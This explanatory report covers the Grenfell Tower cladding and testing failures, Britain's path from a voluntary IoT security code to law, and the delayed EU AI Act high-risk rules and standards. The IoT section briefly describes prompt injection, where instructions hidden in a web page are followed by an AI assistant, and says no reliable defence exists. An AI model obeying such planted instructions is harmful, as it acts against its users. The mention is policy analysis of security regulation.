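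Engineers had designed these tests for wall and ceiling linings in the early stages of a room fire. The equipment covers the edges of the sample. In the first test, the aluminium on an ACM panel can shield the polyethylene, which may melt and flow away without catching fire. The panel then gets a good score because most of its fuel has not burned.

The wording of the guidance made matters worse. The building regulations of the 1970s made clear that a laboratory must test a surface together with whatever it was bonded to. The 1985 guidance left this out and referred to the "surface of a composite product", so readers could assume that an aluminium skin was enough for Class 0, whatever lay behind it. Anthony Burd, a former official, could not explain to the inquiry why the department had chosen a rating for indoor linings to judge outside walls.

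The government had an early warning in April 1991, when a fire climbed all eleven storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool recently fitted with plastic cladding rated Class 0. Everyone escaped. BRE, which the government then owned, investigated and blamed the absence of barriers in the cavity behind the panels, but did not discuss in its report whether the panels themselves had burned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the investigators had probably taken Class 0 to mean non-combustible, and that others at BRE and in the department repeated the mistake. A note written six days after the fire recorded that the department's press office had asked for the fire to be played down.

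A second, more specific warning came in 2001, when BRE ran large-scale tests for the department and a wall of ACM panels with polyethylene cores burned violently. The department kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance.

After the Grenfell fire, ministers argued that the guidance had never allowed such panels. The 2006 edition required "filler material" in the wall to be of limited combustibility, and they took this to include a panel's core. Inside Housing reported that Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the inquiry, rejected this reading in 2018, though she also found that the Grenfell panels did not reach even Class 0. The inquiry later agreed with her that the phrase did not cover the core. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry day 78*, Lane testified that some of the materials on the tower were up to five grades below what the guidance called for.

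### The panel certificate

The panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, came from the French arm of Arconic, an American metals company. Arconic sold them as flat sheets, which a fabricator could rivet to a frame or fold into cassettes, shallow trays that hang from hidden rails. The fabricator for Grenfell Tower made cassettes.

In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel for Arconic. The riveted panels reached Class B. The laboratory had to stop the cassette test early because the panels gave off so much heat, and later tests put cassettes in Class E. Arconic did not give the cassette result to the BBA, which certified the product in January 2008. The BBA stated in the certificate that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface and did not distinguish between the two forms.

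Arconic also relied on British tests of other products. In July 2006 its UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues by email that the company had been giving customers certificates that did not apply to the panels they were buying, to see whether customers would accept them. The inquiry, which quotes the exchange in *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), found no sign that the company then arranged British tests of Reynobond 55 PE.

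Arconic sent the BBA certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, on 23 April 2014, and Harley passed it to the main contractor and the architect. The three recipients had other reasons to be cautious. In *Report of facade expert*, Sakula (2021) pointed out that the British press had covered a series of cladding fires in Dubai and elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates from 2012, and said that the industry should have known the risks of ACM.

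### BS 8414 and the insulation

BS 8414 is a far more realistic test. The laboratory builds a corner section of the complete wall, at least eight metres high, and burns a large stack of timber in an opening at its foot for 30 minutes. Under BR 135, timing begins when a sensor 2.5 metres above the opening has registered 200°C for 30 seconds. The wall fails if, within the next 15 minutes, the temperature at any sensor five metres above the opening stays more than 600°C above its starting level for at least 30 seconds.

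A pass is still limited evidence, because the criteria set no limit on burning pieces that fall off and the result applies only to the exact combination of materials tested. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry added that, even when a wall had passed, fire could spread through it too fast for a "stay put" policy, in which residents remain in their flats while firefighters deal with a fire elsewhere in the building. It found that much of the industry nevertheless assumed a pass proved compliance with B4(1).

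Most of the insulation on the tower was RS5000, a plastic foam made by Celotex. It was combustible, so designers could use it above 18 metres only as part of a wall that had passed the BS 8414 fire test. A wall containing it failed early in 2014. In a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the sensors, and the wall passed. BRE's test report omitted the boards, and Celotex marketed the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres. The inquiry found that Celotex had presented RS5000 to Harley as suitable for Grenfell when it knew that was untrue (BBC, 2024).

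Even a properly obtained pass would not have applied to Grenfell, because the test wall had an outer layer of cement-based panels instead of ACM. Nobody tested Grenfell's combination of materials before the fire. When BRE tested a similar wall for the government that summer, flames passed the top of the rig in under nine minutes.

Kingspan, whose K15 foam covered a small part of the tower, also applied a test result more widely than it justified. One wall containing K15 passed a fire test in 2005, and Kingspan then promoted the foam for tall buildings of any design. It later changed the product but kept using the old result.

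### The council's approval

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and its building control department was responsible for checking the refurbishment. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector fell below the standards of a competent surveyor* reports that the surveyor, John Hoban, admitted he had not read the cladding and insulation specifications in full and might have looked only at the first page of the panel certificate. He also said he was swamped after budget cuts. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell* reports that he had 130 projects at once, including complex ones of a kind he had never handled. The council issued its completion certificate in July 2016.

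A careful surveyor could have noticed that the foam was combustible and that no test covered this wall. The cassette result would have been much harder to discover because Arconic had kept it from the certifier. Hoban was supposed to be the last check on work by an architect, contractors and fire consultants. The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for their safety.

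### The inquiry's findings and the replies

In its final report, published on 4 September 2024, the inquiry blamed the fire on decades of failure by government and industry. Cuffe, in *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*, highlights two of its main conclusions: the government had been "well aware" of the risks, and "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a very significant reason why the tower had such dangerous cladding. After six people died in a fire at Lakanal House in south London, a coroner recommended in 2013 that the government review Approved Document B, but officials failed to act urgently. The inquiry thought the government's enthusiasm for deregulation had caused it to delay or ignore matters of life and death.

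The inquiry found BRE complicit in the Celotex test and criticised its poor reporting and lack of scientific rigour. BRE's roles were hard to reconcile. It wrote the pass criteria, advised the government and, after its privatisation in 1997, earned fees from manufacturers as the only British laboratory accredited to run BS 8414. The inquiry considered the BBA incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. It also faulted Local Authority Building Control, the councils' membership body, for issuing certificates for RS5000 and K15 without proper checks, and the national accreditation service for supervising certifiers too leniently. As with TÜV and the PIP implants, manufacturers paid the bodies that assessed their products.

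Arconic denied selling an unsafe product or misleading any certifier, customer or member of the public. Celotex said that the wall described in its marketing had met the safety criteria in later independent testing. Kingspan accepted that there had been "wholly unacceptable" failings in its British insulation business but said that they had not caused the fire. The BBA said that manufacturers had misled it, and BRE's test manager had denied at the hearings that he knew about the extra boards.

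The public authorities conceded more. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, apologised on behalf of the British state. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report implications for the Council* acknowledges that residents died because of failings by the council and other organisations. No criminal trial has begun. In October 2026, after a nine-year police investigation, prosecutors were still considering charges. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports lawyers' doubts about proving cases with so many potential defendants.

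### What has changed since the fire

The government first made the law more prescriptive. Since December 2018, materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres have had to meet European Class A2-s1,d0 or better, with limited exceptions. Ministers put this requirement in a regulation instead of in guidance, as TFT Consultants' *Timber cladding dealing with an apparent 60 year mistake* describes. The requirement also covers hospitals and care homes, and ministers extended it to hotels in 2022. That year they also banned ACM with a plain polyethylene core on new buildings of any height. BS 8414 remains an option for some other buildings, including flats between 11 and 18 metres. The height limits are open to question, and BRE Global, part of the laboratory group the inquiry criticised, has reviewed them for the government.

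The department did not remove Class 0 from Approved Document B until March 2025, when it also removed the other British ratings for how materials react to fire. The separate British ratings for fire resistance, which is how long a door or wall holds back a fire, will remain until September 2029.

The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator. For blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, developers now need its approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. They can no longer choose a private inspector. Approvals soon took far longer than the 12-week target. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body, as a first step towards the single construction regulator that the inquiry recommended.

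The inquiry also wanted that regulator to certify products, and each certificate to include all the supporting test results. The government accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, but decided that a regulator that issued certificates would have a conflict of interest, so private bodies still certify products. When ministers consulted on reform in February 2025, about two-thirds of construction products had no specific safety rules. Work on the recommendations continues, and the Cabinet Office updated its progress dashboard, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), in October 2026. A new building safety bill would put more pressure on owners to repair dangerous blocks, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the main practical causes of delay to remain.

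### Did the rules fail, or the checks?

One explanation of the disaster is that the law was vague and performance-based. TFT Consultants quote a critic who thought that specific regulations should have kept such cladding off buildings. The engineer Judith Hackitt, who reviewed the system for the government in 2018, put more weight on ignorance, indifference and weak oversight. She wanted to keep rules based on outcomes and make named people responsible for meeting them.

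The inquiry applied the vague legal requirement, B4(1), and correctly found that the walls of Grenfell Tower broke it. Class 0, a precise threshold, was misleading, but people trusted it because it saved them from having to judge the wall as a whole. The older, more prescriptive rules were not reliably safer. The 1965 regulations, which did not apply in inner London, allowed combustible cladding on tall buildings if an eighth of an inch of non-combustible material covered it.

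Even with honest companies and diligent inspectors, the guidance would have allowed dangerous walls. In 1997 an earlier Arconic panel, also with a polyethylene core, passed both British tests for Class 0. In the Edinburgh experiments, fire engulfed ACM panels even when the insulation behind them was mineral wool, which does not burn. A designer could therefore have combined properly certified panels with mineral wool, followed the guidance exactly and still built a wall that would burn from top to bottom. One company's deceit cannot explain the problem, because after the fire the government identified about 500 other tall buildings in England with dangerous ACM from several manufacturers.

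The present ban would have stopped these panels even if Arconic had hidden the cassette result, because the riveted version reached only Class B. This strongly supports prescription where officials already understand a hazard, as they should have by 2001. The ban offers less protection against a new material that performs well in the standard test but badly on a real building. It also depends on test reports that manufacturers commission and certifiers read. Celotex obtained a misleading report from the laboratory that had written the pass criteria.

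## Internet-connected devices: from voluntary code to standard to law in Britain

The British government published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and took it to the standards body ETSI, which turned it into a European standard in 2020. A small part of the code became law in April 2024. The English building regulations, by contrast, started with a broad legal duty and left the detail to guidance.

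Internet-connected devices, which engineers call the internet of things (IoT), include cameras, baby monitors, toys, door locks and thermostats. Many used to leave the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin" and "admin". In 2016, malicious software named Mirai searched the internet for these devices, tried about 60 common factory logins on them and took over hundreds of thousands. Its operators used them to flood other computers with traffic. One attack that October made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. The cameras mostly kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice the takeover or to pay more for a secure model next time.

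### The thirteen guidelines

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) set out voluntary guidelines for manufacturers, online service providers, app developers and retailers. The table shows what happened to each guideline.

| Guideline | What the code asked for | Position since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No default passwords | A unique password for each device, with no reset to a shared one | Legal duty, slightly narrower |
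| 2. Vulnerability disclosure policy | A public contact for reports of security flaws, and timely action on them | Legal duty to publish the contact and response times |
| 3. Keep software updated | Secure, timely updates and a published minimum period of support | Legal duty to publish the period |
| 4. Store credentials securely | No passwords or keys written into the software | Voluntary |
| 5. Communicate securely | Encryption of sensitive data in transit | Voluntary |
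| 6. Minimise exposed attack surfaces | Unused ports and services switched off | Voluntary |
| 7. Ensure software integrity | Checks that detect unauthorised changes | Voluntary |
| 8. Protect personal data | Compliance with data protection law | Already binding under that law |
| 9. Resilience to outages | Devices that keep working, or recover, after a power or network failure | Voluntary |
| 10. Monitor telemetry | A watch for anomalies in any usage data the company collects | Voluntary |
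| 11. Easy deletion of personal data | Simple ways to wipe a device before selling or discarding it | Voluntary |
| 12. Easy installation and maintenance | Few steps and clear guidance | Voluntary |
| 13. Validate input data | Checks on data from users and other systems | Voluntary |

The government prioritised the first three because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. Its notes on the others suggest why they would be harder to write into law. Detailed advice on encryption could quickly become obsolete, and the right level of resilience depends on what a device is for, since a working door lock matters more in a power cut than a working speaker.

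Engineers already knew of the measures in the code, but manufacturers had not bothered to adopt them. David Rogers, who helped to write the code, admitted in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018) that nothing in it was groundbreaking and that many of the measures were easy to implement.

### The European standard

ETSI issued a first version of the code as a technical specification in 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), kept the thirteen headings, added a section on data protection and set out 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. Each of these "provisions" has its own number, so a legislator can refer to one without adopting the rest.

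Pandza and Meister, who presented the standard for ETSI, described a "jungle of guidance" that left manufacturers unsure where to begin. They said the standard covered every major large-scale attack on consumer devices up to then, including Mirai and its successors, and would raise security from "near-zero to a good level". It specifies results more often than methods, partly so that small companies could use it. ETSI lets anyone download it for free, which avoids the dispute over paying to read the law.

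### Eight years of counting

Guideline 2 is easy to measure by checking whether a company has a page telling people how to report a flaw. Copper Horse, Rogers's consultancy, has searched for such pages every year since 2018, starting with 332 manufacturers of popular devices from around the world. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest results.

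| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Britain published the code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI published the European standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passed the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Copper Horse greatly enlarged its sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The legal duties took effect |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

By March 2020 the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, was using the early figures to argue for compulsory rules, and the government had announced that it would legislate. A Copper Horse researcher called it "pretty damning" that most companies gave security researchers no way to contact them, according to IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020). Four years after the code appeared, nearly three-quarters of manufacturers still had no page for reporting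 security flaws, although one costs very little to set up. This is strong evidence that voluntary uptake was too slow, at least for this guideline. Nobody has comparable figures for most of the code's other twelve guidelines.

### What the law requires

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the British regime as the world's first legislation on the security of these products. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since a Californian law had required reasonable security features, including better passwords, from January 2020.

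The Act gives ministers the power to set security requirements by regulation, so they could make more of the code compulsory without a new Act. The first set, the UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), took effect on 29 April 2024 and contains three duties:

- **Passwords.** Each must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. A manufacturer cannot number them in sequence ("password1", "password2") or derive them from public information. The rule does not apply while a device is in its factory state, so a shared password is still legal for the initial set-up if the buyer then has to replace it.
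- **Reports of flaws.** The manufacturer must publish a contact and say when a person who reports a problem will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. The information must be free, in English and available without handing over personal details.
- **Updates.** The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, with an end date, and cannot shorten it afterwards.

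Ministers left out the more demanding half of guidelines 2 and 3. The code recommended that companies act on reports in good time and provide timely updates. The regulations only require them to say when they will reply to reports and how long they will provide updates, with no minimum period. These duties are precise and easy to check, but a company can comply fully and still leave a known flaw unfixed.

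The regulations use the European standard as an optional route to compliance. For example, if a manufacturer meets provision 5.1-1 on passwords, and 5.1-2 where relevant, the law treats it as having met the password duty. This treatment is firmer than the EU's presumption of conformity, which an authority can rebut. In December 2025 the UK Government added two more routes, so a device with a current Japanese or Singaporean security label satisfies all three duties.

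Britain's regulations cite the standard's June 2020 edition, which ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) has replaced. This outdated citation does less harm than OSHA's did, because a manufacturer can ignore the standard and comply with the duties directly. The rules also have large gaps. They exempt desktop and laptop computers unless the manufacturer designs them exclusively for children under 14. They also exempt medical devices and most vehicles, some of which have their own security rules. Ministers must publish a review by April 2029.

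### Light enforcement, and a modest effect

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the Act. It can issue notices ordering a company to comply, stop selling a device or recall it. Ignoring a notice is a crime, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations*. *New product security regime for smart devices*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

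In the first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 devices and found that 75% of those within the law's scope did not fully comply. It also checked the reporting policies of 152 manufacturers and reminded more than half of them what the law required. In the second year, OPSS assessed over 100 products and more than 200 policies, and said it was gathering evidence for future enforcement. It did not publish a comparable failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether compliance improved.

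The regulator, OPSS, has relied on advice so far. It published several formal actions for October 2025 to March 2026, covering products such as toys, foaming soap and cable, but none were under the 2022 Act. Its lists for the first months of the regime and for April 2025 onwards have no heading for connected products. Relying on advice is defensible in the first year of a new law, but becomes harder to defend if most of the devices inspectors examine still fail, because manufacturers will learn that the large fines are not imposed in practice.

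The Copper Horse figures suggest that the law has still had some effect. The share of manufacturers with a reporting page rose by almost 12 percentage points in the year the duties took effect, the biggest rise in the series. Some new policies mention the Act. The share that also gave a timetable for replies, as the Act requires, more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. These figures are worldwide, and some of the manufacturers may not sell in Britain.

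Manufacturers sold by major retailers better represent what British buyers encounter. In 2025 Panesar and colleagues looked at up to 15 popular manufacturers at each of several retailers. In Britain, 86% of them had a reporting policy, up from 73% a year earlier. The figure was 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, but 60% at Amazon's British site. At American retailers the share rose faster, from 45% to 78%, without a federal law like Britain's. Foreign laws may explain part of that rise, since a web page published for British customers is visible everywhere. The samples are also small, and the method of choosing them changed.

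A policy does not guarantee that anyone reads the reports. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, replied to 11% of reports within the time recommended by the company that hosts its reporting system. Several firms put their new policies in the legal section of their websites, where security researchers seldom look.

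### Foreign labels and the Cyber Resilience Act

Other governments have reused the standard in different ways. Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) describes it in *Consumer IoT* as voluntary for manufacturers and links it to a label for shoppers. Singapore's label is voluntary for most devices but mandatory for home routers. It has four levels, of which the lowest relies on the manufacturer's own declaration and the upper two require laboratory tests. Australia adopted the standard word for word as a national standard in 2025, and from March 2026 it imposed duties that largely match Britain's.

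The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, goes much further than Britain's law. It covers almost all hardware and software that can connect to another device or network, including the laptops that Britain exempts. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027 they must also sell products without known exploitable flaws, give them secure default settings, keep a list of each product's software components and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally of at least five years. The largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

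The Act follows the usual European pattern of essential requirements, harmonised standards and a CE mark. Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Makers of some more sensitive products, such as smart door locks and baby monitors, can do so only if they apply harmonised standards or an equivalent that the Act recognises. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

Much therefore depends on the standards, which were still drafts in January 2026. Panesar and colleagues had trouble even finding the draft on handling vulnerabilities. They complained that it seemed to ignore the experience of security researchers and would let a manufacturer offer an ordinary customer service address for vulnerability reports, which had worked disastrously in the past. The EU had recently had a similar problem with EN 18031, a harmonised standard for radio equipment that allowed users to choose to have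 no password. When the Commission cited the standard in January 2025, it withheld the presumption of conformity from devices that offered that choice.

### The same path for AI security

Britain began the same sequence for artificial intelligence on 31 January 2025, when the science and technology department published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The code covers protecting AI systems from attack, but not other harms such as biased decisions. An attacker might add false examples to the training data, steal the model, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read and follow, which is known as prompt injection.

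The code has thirteen principles, arranged by stage:

- **Design:** train staff about AI threats, design for security, assess the risks and keep people responsible for the system.
- **Development:** track and protect data and models, secure the computers they run on, check suppliers, document data and prompts, and test before release.
- **Deployment:** tell users how the system uses their data and what its limits are.
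- **Maintenance:** supply security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models securely.

Two of the three device duties have close equivalents here. Developers and the organisations that run AI systems should publish a policy for reporting flaws, and developers should provide security updates where possible. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

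ETSI moved faster this time, publishing the principles as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and dividing them into 72 provisions. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. The specification needed only the approval of an ETSI committee, whereas national standards bodies voted on the European standard. Both documents assign tasks to developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI and the "data custodians" who control the data. Both exclude systems that academics build only for research.

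A company can use either document as a checklist, and a buyer can write it into a contract. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many do. No British law appears to refer to the code or the standards, and EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act, whose own harmonised standards are not yet in place. For now, the Cyber Resilience Act may do more to make AI security a legal requirement, because it covers AI software that companies sell as a product or build into one. It generally does not cover chatbots that people use only through a website.

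AI security shares only some of the conditions that helped the device code become law. Engineers had known for years how to avoid default passwords. AI developers can use existing measures such as access controls, but they have no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there might never be one. Ministers could ban default passwords such as "admin" without taking any useful product off the market, whereas a ban on systems vulnerable to prompt injection would currently remove most AI assistants that read outside documents.

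Inspectors can also check compliance with the device duties by buying a camera and visiting a website. They could check an AI developer's reporting policy on its website too, but they would need access to the company to check whether it had protected its training data. Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI services. A camera's manufacturer, importer and shop all have duties under the 2022 Act. An AI service may combine one company's model with a second company's software and a third's data, and any of them can change its part overnight.

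An independent survey tracked the device code from its first year and gave ministers evidence that the voluntary approach had not worked. Someone could start a similar survey for AI at little cost by counting the developers that publish a way to report flaws and say how long they will support each model. Those two practices would also be the easiest to require by law first. The device code took five and a half years to lead to its first legal duties, and at that pace the AI code would do so in the summer of 2030.

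## The EU AI Act: high-risk rules that waited for their standards

The European Union started with a law for artificial intelligence, whereas Britain wrote a voluntary code for connected devices and made part of it law six years later. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, imposes broad duties on providers of high-risk AI systems and relies on harmonised standards to explain what those duties mean in practice. Many of the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment postponing the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

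### Which AI systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and adds few duties for most others. High-risk systems fall in between. A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of how it is used.

The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an independent assessment of that product. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is a typical case. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrowed this group. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as having a safety function. Machinery now has its own route, and the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

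The other route depends on an annex that lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only particular uses in each area count, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates in employment. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow, low-risk task, but it must document its reasons, and it can never claim one for a system that profiles people. A program that converts every CV to the same layout might therefore be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be. *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the draft guidelines in which the Commission interprets these boundaries.

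Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. An employer that buys a CV-screening program has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee it. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

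### From legal duty to test: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a small company sells a tool that reads applications for warehouse jobs, scores each one and passes the best to a recruiter. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for the tool, and Article 17 for the company. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the Act with the recent changes. The last column gives invented examples of checks a standard could add.

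| Article | What the provider must do | A check that a standard could set |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is "acceptable" | A list of the ways the tool could reject people unfairly, each with a test, a limit and a named person who signs it off |
| 10. Data | Use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and look for bias | A minimum number of test CVs from each sex and age group |
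| 11. Technical documentation | Record the design and the test results before sale | A file complete enough for another engineer to repeat the tests |
| 12. Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | An entry for every application with the date, score and software version |
| 13. Instructions | Tell users what the system can do and where it may fail | Error rates for each group, and a list of the jobs the company has tested |
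| 14. Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | A trial in which recruiters receive some deliberately wrong scores and must catch a set share of them |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | A limit on how many suitable applicants the tool rejects, and stable scores when an applicant changes only the font or adds hidden text |
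| 17. Quality management | Follow written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and changes | An audit of what staff did the last time they retrained the tool |

An inspector can easily check whether a log exists, but checking accuracy is much harder, because the provider has to decide what a correct answer is before it can count errors.

Suppose the company collects 2,000 old applications and asks experienced recruiters to judge them without seeing the tool's scores. The recruiters consider 400 of the applicants suitable. The tool passes 500, of whom 320 are suitable and 180 are not. It judges 87% of the applications correctly, but a program that rejected everybody would be right about 80% of them. The tool passes 80% of the suitable applicants and rejects the other 20%. Of the applicants it passes, 64% are suitable. The employer may care most about this last figure because it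 determines how much time recruiters waste, while an applicant cares about the chance of being wrongly rejected.

All of these numbers describe the same tool, and Article 15 does not specify which one has to be "appropriate" or how high it must be. A standard could name the measure, describe how to assemble the test data and require enough cases for a reliable result. If the test data contained only 20 suitable applicants over 60, for example, the estimated share of them that the tool finds could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

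A standard could also set a pass mark, but no single figure would suit both tumour detectors and CV-screening tools, which these standards have to cover. A general standard will more likely set out how each provider should choose and justify its own limit. That leaves providers considerable freedom, which is awkward for the Commission because its checklist for reviewing the standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, also included clear, verifiable requirements among the characteristics it expected of the standards.

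The provider of a CV-screening tool can assess its own compliance whether or not it uses a harmonised standard. Without one, the provider faces more legal uncertainty, because an authority might reject the measures it has chosen. The lack of standards affects providers of some biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, more. They can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise pay a notified body to do the assessment.

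### The request and the missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, which its *General FAQ* lists: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so the committee had to begin work on standards for a law whose wording could change.

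The first deadline for the standards was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed it. In June 2025 the Commission issued an amended request that matched the final Act and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. They had already announced in April that the work would continue into 2026, as Euronews reported at the time.

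On 30 September the technical boards that supervise the committees stopped JTC 21 from starting any project unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. In mid-October they also decided that a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The ordinary working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

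The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes both sets of measures. Within days, leaders of several of the standards projects objected that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were "exceptional" and necessary for timely delivery, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports. They also pointed out that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

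The objectors were right that the shortcut changed more than the timetable. Under it, if national bodies approve a draft at enquiry, the committee publishes the standard and leaves their comments for the next edition. A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap in a test for bias, even if a consumer group had already found the gap. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause the delay the shortcut was meant to avoid.

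### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or in December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Parliament and the Council kept only those final dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, a year later than planned. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. They also prevent companies that take part in JTC 21 from delaying their own legal duties by working slowly, which the original proposal would have allowed.

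Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation is dated 8 July. A preparatory text from the European Parliament and Council (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were postponed partly because standards were late, but also because member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities and arrangements for independent assessment. Some countries would therefore have had nobody ready to inspect a CV tool in August 2026, even if JTC 21 had met every deadline.

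Applicants will also have to wait past the new dates for protection. A provider that puts a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and legally keep selling it unchanged. Since most software needs frequent changes, this exemption may not last long for many products, but it gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

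The same regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of systems not designed for this must still take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Legislators were willing to leave this vague duty to the authorities and courts, without waiting for a standard to define it, when they considered the harm urgent and the conduct plainly wrong.

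### EN 18286, the first standard

The first of the requested standards is EN 18286, on quality management. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard does not seem to have used the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC had published it by 30 July, when they said it "changes everything" in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

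EN 18286 had no legal effect until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation, made through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard now creates a presumption of conformity, but the duty it supports will not apply for another year.

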